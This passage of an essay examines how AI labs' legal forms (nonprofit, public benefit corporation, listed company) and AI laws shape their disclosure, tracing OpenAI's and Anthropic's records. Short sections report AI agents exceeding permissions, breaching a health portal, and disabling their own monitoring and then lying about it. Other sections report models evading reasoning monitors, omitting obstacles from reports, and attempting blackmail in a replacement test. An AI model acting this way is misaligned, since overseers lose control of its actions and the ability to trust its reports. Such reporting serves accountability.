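- objective facts about the results, judged by those standards;
- an assessment of the company's success.

The board picks both the objectives and the standards. A lab could make publishing every hazard test one of its objectives, or it could measure its benefit to humanity by counting users. It must give the statement only to stockholders, though its charter or bylaws can require it to publish the statement or issue it more often. The PBC chapter sets no penalty for a late or uninformative statement.

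Section 365 sets out the duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, and section 367 limits who can sue to enforce it. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Plaintiffs suing a PBC worth $500 billion would therefore need $10 billion of stock while it was private, but only $2 million once it was listed. Anthropic's listing greatly increased the number of investors who could bring such a case.

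Users, researchers and people whom a model might harm cannot sue to enforce these provisions, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. A stockholder who can sue would still find it hard to win, since directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A decision to keep training data secret from competitors would easily meet this standard.

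Nevada's requirements are stricter on paper. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* requires a benefit corporation to send shareholders a report every year, within 120 days of the end of its financial year or along with its other annual reports. The report must measure the company's social and environmental performance against an outside body's standard, describe anything that hindered the public benefit, and include the board's opinion on whether the company failed in its purpose. The company must also post the report on its website. It may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information, and a lab could plausibly argue that "proprietary" covers nearly everything technical about its models.

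Nevada's law allows a lawsuit over a company's failure to post its report, while Delaware's chapter has no equivalent for its statement. Few people can sue, again including directors and holders of 2% of a class of shares. If the company had no excuse, a court may make it pay the plaintiff's expenses. The statute does not list the attorney general as a possible plaintiff, although a company's articles can add others to the list. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless reported in 2025 that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. xAI was subject to Nevada's law while it was a benefit corporation.

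Legal scholars disagree about how much these obligations matter. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that they matter little. Benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and a company that cares only about profit can satisfy all three while using public benefit as a pretext. The professors expected public benefit corporation status to be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI if it gave up nonprofit control. They had more hope for arrangements that change who chooses the directors, such as Anthropic's trust.

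Section 365 protects PBC directors who want to be open. Suppose a board publishes the results of a failed hazard test and the lab loses a large customer. If a shareholder sues, the directors can defend the decision under that section without claiming that publication helped the share price. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for startups, says that directors are shielded when their decisions are informed and disinterested and serve a rational purpose. It advises boards to record that they balanced the various interests.

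This protection is real but probably adds little, and on disclosure the critics have the better argument. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that courts already give directors of ordinary companies considerable freedom under the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith and with care. Such directors can usually defend publication as an investment in reputation. PBC status helps most when that defense isn't believable, for example if a lab gave a valuable safety technique to all its rivals at once. It also protects a board that chooses secrecy as much as one that chooses openness.

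McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested that governments might appoint a minority of directors or send observers to board meetings, partly to give regulators information. No existing legal form includes either arrangement, and both would inform officials rather than the public.

### Listed companies

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business, finances and main risks, and attach its charter, bylaws and important contracts. Once listed, it must file annual and interim reports, and report certain major events, including a serious cyberattack, within four business days. Regulation FD forbids it to give important information to favored investors before everyone else. Anyone can download a listed lab's bylaws, so an ordinary listed company must reveal more about its governing documents than the nonprofit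 that refused WIRED's request.

Securities law mostly requires companies to disclose material information, which means roughly whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. An investor may well want to know that a lab depends on one chip supplier, or that customers are leaving. A model's parameter count will rarely qualify. A dangerous ability may be material if it could lead to lawsuits or a ban, but a company can often meet the requirement with a general warning that its products might cause harm.

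Materiality also limits what subsidiaries disclose. For Google DeepMind, the test is what matters to an investor in Alphabet, and most facts about one model are too minor to count. Private companies in Britain do file annual accounts, and journalists have used those of DeepMind's British company to learn what it spends on staff. An American subsidiary or private company usually files nothing comparable, though if it raises money privately, it may have to file a short notice with the SEC that names its executives and gives the size of the offering.

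Rules against misleading statements affect how a lab frames its disclosures more than reporting duties do. A company is liable to buyers for a material falsehood in its prospectus even if the error was honest, but its directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For other statements, investors generally sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or recklessness and also covers private companies that sell shares. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that half-truths can violate the rule's provision on misleading statements, but pure silence does not.

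That is close to Grossman's model, in which a seller may stay quiet but may not lie. In practice, it gives a lab's lawyers a reason to cut specific claims about what a model can do, since a vague boast is hard to prove false and saying nothing is mostly safe. Warnings help a lab defend itself against later lawsuits, so a frightening list of risks in a prospectus, including Anthropic's, is weak evidence that the lab is unusually candid.

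An offering also restricts what a company may say outside the prospectus. During the "quiet period," regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an illegal offer to sell them. Anthropic announced its confidential draft in seven sentences under Rule 135, which permits a bare notice of a planned offering. It said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and included nothing about its AI. Companies may generally keep releasing the kind of factual business information they released before. A lab that regularly publishes system cards, which report a model's tests and risks, can therefore continue, but one that has never published them has a reason to wait.

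The SEC's confidential review, which Anthropic and OpenAI both used, delays public disclosure. A company can submit drafts privately as long as it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

### AI laws that apply to every form

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. These large developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and they must review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

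SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every covered developer must state the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law thus makes part of a system card compulsory, but it does not require developers to disclose a model's architecture or size, and they may redact trade secrets. A separate California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data.

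Some of the information SB 53 requires goes only to officials. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so to some extent it regulates how developers frame that risk as well as the facts they state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

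Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's text. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These incident rules have a large gap. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose its AI agents' recent misbehaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The definitions in SB 53 show how such events can fall outside the law. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed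 to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said it would write a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Johnston wanted the laws expanded instead, so that the public would hear of the next incident at any company.

The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure about the systems themselves. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider must document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and computing power, and give this file to the EU's AI Office on request, but does not have to publish it. The provider must also give a shorter version to companies that build products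 on the model and publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of any legal form are exempt from the documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open licence and make its parameters and architecture public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

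The heaviest duties fall on large commercial labs because the thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. SB 53 doesn't cover Ai2, which is too small. It also wouldn't cover a lab that matched the leading models using fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous its model was.

The new laws make it harder to compare labs by legal form. If a PBC and an ordinary company both publish safety frameworks in 2026, they may simply be obeying the same statute. Legal form can affect only what labs disclose beyond the legal minimum, so frameworks and system cards from before 2026 are better evidence of what labs would do voluntarily, at least in the United States.

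### What outsiders can learn from the form alone

The table leaves out the AI laws and assumes a US lab that discloses nothing voluntarily. None of the documents listed has to state a model's architecture, size, training data or test results.

| Legal form | What anyone can obtain | What only owners or officials receive | Consequence of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Three latest tax returns and the exemption application; in California, audited accounts if revenue is $2 million or more | Information that an attorney general obtains as supervisor | $20 a day, up to $10,000 per return; $5,000 if wilful |
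| Delaware PBC, private | Certificate of incorporation, which names the public benefit | Benefit statement for stockholders at least every two years | None in the PBC chapter |
| Nevada benefit corporation, private | Articles of incorporation; yearly benefit report without pay, financial or proprietary information | Full benefit report for shareholders | Lawsuit by a director or a holder of 2% of a share class |
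| Ordinary company, private | Certificate of incorporation; sometimes a short notice of a share sale | Whatever investors negotiate | Depends on the investors' contracts |
| Listed company, ordinary or PBC | Prospectus, charter, bylaws, important contracts, annual and interim reports | Draft prospectus during SEC review | SEC penalties and investor lawsuits |
| Subsidiary of a listed company | The parent's filings, which cover the lab only where it matters to the parent's investors | Internal reports to the parent | Falls on the parent, as for any listed company |

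## OpenAI under three legal forms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, became a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control in March 2019, and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) on October 28, 2025. For most of that time, no law required it to publish facts about its models, so it largely chose what to disclose. Comparing the three periods shows whether those choices changed with its legal form.

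This comparison removes some of the selection effect in comparisons between labs, because the organisation and several of its leaders stayed the same. But OpenAI also grew. It had 55 staff in July 2017, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week. A change in disclosure may have come from that growth rather than from the change in legal form.

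### Early plans to publish less

OpenAI's leaders were planning limits on openness before they had any investors. In November 2015, Sam Altman proposed that the bylaws of OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit, require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule.

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and linked to a blog post that argued this. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, summarized the post's argument for Musk. He wrote that if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

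Sutskever agreed, writing that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" and copied in Altman and the co-founder Greg Brockman. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the full exchange, a court document from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

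Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes." OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but the quotation in its summary stopped just before that remark. The remark matches Bostrom's observation that researchers prefer employers who let them publish. It suggests that the nonprofit's early openness was partly self-interested, and that this motive would weaken once OpenAI was famous enough to attract researchers without it.

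In the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI expressed concern in the Charter about a race to build powerful AI, but did not give competition as a reason to publish less.

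### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI acted on the forecast on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word of a text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and described the training data as 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI had picked pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. It also published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

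OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full GPT-2 model, which are the parameter values needed to run it. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It quoted the Charter's forecast, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model.

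OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019, it published a version with 345 million parameters and gave two larger ones to partners who were studying the risks. Among other factors, it weighed how soon others were likely to replicate the model. It released the full version that November.

A timeline in OpenAI's six-month review records that researchers from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the large versions of GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2. Hugging Face, an ordinary company, decided against releasing a large model based on GPT-2. Fear of misuse led a nonprofit, a university and a company to much the same decision within a few months.

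OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model while it was a nonprofit and released it after becoming a capped-profit company. This is only weak evidence against the idea that seeking profit makes labs disclose less, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 just 25 days before the change and was about to seek investors. OpenAI's Jack Clark told TechCrunch that the company had been discussing the new structure with everyone involved for more than a year.

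### The capped-profit years

OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company on March 11, 2019, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It had about 100 employees. It wrote that "our day-to-day work is not changing" and that it was developing new technology, not commercial products. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. TechCrunch expected OpenAI to keep publishing important papers but thought readers would now have more reason to attribute a profit motive to it.

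OpenAI kept publishing papers after its legal form changed. Fourteen months later, in May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in more detail than OpenAI had given for GPT-2. The paper gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and listed settings such as the learning rate for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. It also listed five sources of training data, with the amount of text in each and its share of the training mix. About 60% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and 3% from Wikipedia.

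They also gave the total computing power, and an outsider could check the figure against the rest of the paper. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, so the total is

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

In the paper, OpenAI even admitted that a bug had left some of the test material in the training data, and that it had not fixed the problem because retraining the model would have cost too much.

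OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, however, but sold access to the model. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product. A model that anyone could download would have been harder to sell, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the weights even while it was still publishing the method.

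By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding its method too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

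One chart in the GPT-4 report shows how performance improves with computing power, but it sets GPT-4's computing power at 1, so readers can see the trend but not the amount. OpenAI also planned to share technical details privately with selected outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI was much more forthcoming about what GPT-4 could do. It published results on dozens of exams, including some poor scores. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a programming competition site. OpenAI disclosed that the training data had included part of one mathematics benchmark, and that it had dropped another benchmark after finding parts of it in the training data. It also attached a long system card on risks such as disinformation, cyberattacks and privacy violations. No AI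 law required any of these disclosures in 2023.

In August 2025, OpenAI published two very different accounts of new models within two days. The first, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), accompanied two models whose weights anyone may download and modify. It gives the larger model's size as 116.8 billion parameters, describes its architecture in detail and puts its training time at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI also trained a version of the larger model to be dangerous, to find out what an attacker could achieve, and published the results. An appendix lists recommendations from outside experts that OpenAI did not adopt.

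The second account was the system card for GPT-5, the model that would run ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI described the training data only as diverse datasets and did not give the model's size. The company was more candid about hazards. As a precaution, it treated one version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

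OpenAI had the same legal form, leaders and rivals on both dates, so none of these can explain the difference. But the two models differed in commercial value, since GPT-5 was the main product and gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI also found that existing open models nearly matched the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss added little risk. In the terms of the worked example, gpt-oss had both a low proprietary cost of publishing and a low expected harm.

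### Models under the PBC

The PBC has published much the same kind of information as the capped-profit company did. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. In the system card, it described the training data in nearly the same words as for GPT-5, as a mixture of public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

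InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a data centre in Texas. Readers cannot calculate the total computing power used in training, as they could for GPT-3, without the number of hours and the type of chip. The chip count indicates the scale of OpenAI's operation but does not help readers assess the model.

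OpenAI also continued to disclose hazards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes several unflattering findings from OpenAI's November 2026 system card. The two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. In the same post, thezvi criticizes OpenAI's safety plans but credits the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. SB 53 was in force by then, however, so these disclosures are weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than the GPT-4 system card was.

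The table compares the main models. It leaves out several from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model and date | Legal form | Parameters | Training data | Computing power | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Nonprofit | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages; method of selection given | None known | Small version at first; full version in November 2019 | OpenAI |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Capped-profit company | 175 billion | Five sources, with amounts and shares | 3.14 × 10^23 operations | Withheld | Brown and colleagues |
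| GPT-4, March 2023 | Capped-profit company | Withheld | "Publicly available" and licensed data | Withheld | Withheld | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Capped-profit company | 116.8 billion | Trillions of tokens; general subjects only | 2.1 million H100 hours | Released | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Capped-profit company | None known | General description | None known | Withheld | OpenAI |
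| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | PBC | None known | General description | None known | Withheld | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | PBC | None known | None known | More than 100,000 chips; no total | Withheld | InfoCity |

Detail about training data declined more consistently than other kinds of disclosure. Even when OpenAI released gpt-oss for free download, it described the training data only as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Copyright lawsuits may be part of the reason, since a precise list of sources would help the plaintiffs.

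As its Charter forecast, OpenAI now publishes less about how it makes its main models and far more about their risks.

### Whether profit made OpenAI secretive

In the emails of 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI had neither investors nor a product, Altman and Sutskever were already planning to restrict what they shared. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the common account that OpenAI was open as a nonprofit and became secretive once it could make money.

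The timing of the sparse reports doesn't fit that account either. In the fourteen months after the change of form, OpenAI released GPT-2's weights and published the GPT-3 paper, its most detailed description of a flagship model. Disclosure fell abruptly between the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and the GPT-4 report in 2023. OpenAI was a capped-profit company throughout that period, so its legal form cannot have determined how much it published.

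But OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing less did change. Sutskever's email, the Charter and the GPT-2 announcement all cited danger to the public. The GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety, with competition first. By then OpenAI had a popular product and billions of dollars of investment from Microsoft. This change is the best evidence in the record that commercial interests made OpenAI more secretive.

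Defenders of the commercial explanation can also reply that the need for capital affected OpenAI well before March 2019. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might take up to $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash donations. In September 2017, Musk registered a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new form, a year and a half before the capped-profit company existed.

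This reply weakens the evidence from the Charter and GPT-2. OpenAI already expected to need investors when it forecast that it would publish less, and a lab in that position has a reason to keep valuable methods secret.

The reply is weaker against the 2016 email. In February 2016, a few weeks after writing it, Sutskever told Musk that AI mainly lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. He evidently did not yet think that OpenAI's success depended on raising billions, so the need for capital does not easily explain the email. But the email shows only what he intended for a distant stage of AI development, and it does not prove that a nonprofit OpenAI would have hidden GPT-4's size.

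A nonprofit can also be very competitive. In the same month, Musk urged OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months and warned against underestimating competitors. Sutskever's July 2017 plan included having the best AI results every year and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage." OpenAI therefore had reasons to protect its methods from rivals even though it could not distribute a profit. In the racing model's terms, its enmity may have been high.

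OpenAI published most of these emails in posts about Musk's lawsuit, choosing them to show that he had accepted less openness and a for-profit company. The court document confirms the wording of the most important of these emails, but other emails might give a different impression.

Most plausibly, the need for capital pushed OpenAI both to change its legal form and to disclose less. The form may still have contributed indirectly. A nonprofit funded by donations could not have afforded to train GPT-4, so it would have had no such model to describe or conceal. The capped-profit company allowed OpenAI to raise the money, which created the conditions in which it could benefit from secrecy. That effect took about four years to appear in a flagship model's report, and serious competitors emerged during those years, which may explain much of it.

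### The 2025 agreements

OpenAI's need for capital also led it to become a public benefit corporation. In late 2024, it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, according to the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim. That December, OpenAI wrote that investors providing this much money needed ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. Its first plan would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects.

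After months of criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Rose Chan Loui, an expert in nonprofit law, then told ProMarket that one unsettled question was how the nonprofit's directors would be kept fully informed about the company's technology.

The final agreements of October 2025 contain 20 requirements, and several answer that question or concern other kinds of disclosure. Not For Private Gain describes them in detail:

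- The nonprofit must have access to the company's advanced research, intellectual property, models and employees.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must continue, under a chair who is not on the company's board. Its power to halt a release applies even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must report to the public, not only to its stockholders, at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
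- The attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights over the company.
- Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties.

None of these requires OpenAI to publish a model's size, training data or test results. They mainly help the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general find out more. The public gets the annual report, but the company largely decides what to put in it. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the full scope of the safety committee's powers.

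Directors who sit on both boards should already know a good deal about the business, but they are less likely to use the nonprofit's right to information to demand documents that could embarrass the company, because they share responsibility for its decisions. The agreements required the nonprofit to have a second director from outside the company's board within a year, but a month before the deadline Zico Kolter was still the only one.

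The attorneys general also had the company adopt the Charter as its principles for pursuing its mission. They wanted this partly because OpenAI had promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI had also predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, so the agreements preserved that prediction too. The promise to stop competing is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concluded that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

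In 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles. In *Their principles*, the newsletter writer caput found that the statement left out the promise to help a rival and instead committed OpenAI to being transparent about when, how and why its principles change. It is unclear whether the new statement replaces the Charter for the purposes of the agreements.

### The word "safely"

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The previous return had described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Ebrahim noticed the change and argued that it signaled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. Fortune (2026) reported in February that every earlier return had included the word "safely," although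 the original 2015 goal, as OpenAI has quoted it, did not.

The new wording of the mission in OpenAI's tax return is much older than the conversion to a PBC. OpenAI gave its mission in almost exactly these words in the Charter of April 2018, and in December 2024 it wrote that it had rephrased the mission when it created the capped-profit structure. The Charter and the 2019 announcement both follow the mission with a commitment to try to build safe AGI. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's priorities shifted in 2025, although its timing made it look like part of the conversion.

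OpenAI's mission statements are evidence of inconsistent disclosure. For several years, the mission it reported to the tax authorities included safety and freedom from the need for profit, while the one on its website included neither. The website version was closer to how OpenAI was operating, since by then it was raising money from investors who expected a return.

Ebrahim's concern about accountability is more persuasive. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and the mission no longer mentions safety. A director could therefore argue that releasing a useful but risky model benefits humanity. The Charter's section on long-term safety is the obvious answer, so it matters more whether the Charter still applies.

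### Incident reports in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, did things they were not supposed to do. It disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The longest known delay in telling an affected government was in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

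OpenAI was quicker to disclose two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It published them on October 20 and described them as recent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that one agent had falsely denied what it did, and that OpenAI admitted it could not fully explain the behaviour.

OpenAI deserves credit for these reports because they were voluntary. But they cannot show whether becoming a PBC made it more or less candid. Its earlier models did much less on their own, so there are no similar incidents from its nonprofit and capped-profit years to compare. It is also hard to tell how complete the record is, because the public can learn of an incident months after it happened.

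Commercial interest can also make it easier to disclose bad news. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported results from an internal test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, the new model never exceeded its permissions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, had done so 48% of the time. The older model's poor result made the new one look better, so OpenAI took little commercial risk by including it.

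## Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind

OpenAI's funding, products and rivals all changed at around the same time as its legal form, so the effects are hard to separate. Three other labs went through different combinations of these changes. Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021, but it sold shares to the public in November 2026. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation after about a year. DeepMind spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure and never got one.

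### Who chooses Anthropic's board

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic's structure therefore had to reassure investors as well as protect its mission.

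The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power in stages. In the original design, which the Future of Life Institute summarizes, the trustees would get more board seats over four years as Anthropic passed certain dates and raised certain amounts of money. They pick their own successors, in consultation with the company. The rules in the prospectus, which NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe, work like this:

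1. The trust holds the only Class T share, with which it elects and removes the Class T directors. They make up a majority of the board.
2. The founders hold the only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides.
3. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors and on most other questions put to shareholders.
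4. Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, but all of them together never have more than 49.9%.

Four of the seven founders can therefore fill every seat that the trust does not, even if all the other shareholders object.

There are two more classes of shares. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Employees hold Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on special matters. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, found that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

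These employee votes affect whether anyone can overrule the trust. In the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. From the rules in the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. A similar alliance of staff and investors forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back in 2023, though OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave because they lacked the formal vote that Anthropic's staff have.

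The founders' control will end eventually, but accounts differ on when. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts it about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, while Fortune reported 90 days. The trust will then be the most powerful body. The Standard reports that the board will also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder.

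The trustees have no direct power over publication in any of these accounts, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To make Anthropic publish a hazard test, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people willing to instruct the chief executive. They have a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety framework, the board was also to consult the trust before changing the framework. But thezvi judged that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Anthropic's founders probably have much more influence than the trust over what the company discloses.

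### What Anthropic publishes about Claude

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which Anthropic published in April 2022, described models of up to 52 billion parameters and explained how they were trained. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023 without giving the model's size, and outsiders are still guessing at the sizes of newer Claude models. The change coincided with Anthropic having a product to sell. The company was a PBC on both dates, and the trust did not yet exist on either.

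Anthropic has been much more open about hazards. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long but describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and material from contractors. In one test, Anthropic gave the model fictional emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. No US AI law then required Anthropic to publish this result, which drew unwelcome press coverage.

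The system cards of 2026 follow the same pattern. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists scores from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Readers learn how the models rank by size but not their actual sizes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cautioned that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

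Anthropic's mixture of secrecy about training and openness about danger stems from a belief that predates its PBC form and its trust. OpenAI predicted the same mixture in its 2018 Charter, before Anthropic existed, and TIME reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of that document. He brought the policy with him to Anthropic, which makes this about as clear a selection effect as the record offers.

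### What the listing revealed

By September 28, 2026, Reuters was reporting the contents of Anthropic's leaked confidential draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after raising $81.3 billion.

The public learned a great deal about the business. The L.A. Times took these figures from the prospectus:

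- Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.
- The operating loss was $693 million. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.
- The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.
- Anthropic had committed itself to paying $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary.

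These figures describe the company, not its models. Anthropic would have had to publish them even if it were an ordinary company rather than a PBC. SpaceX likewise had to disclose the losses of its AI business for its listing in June.

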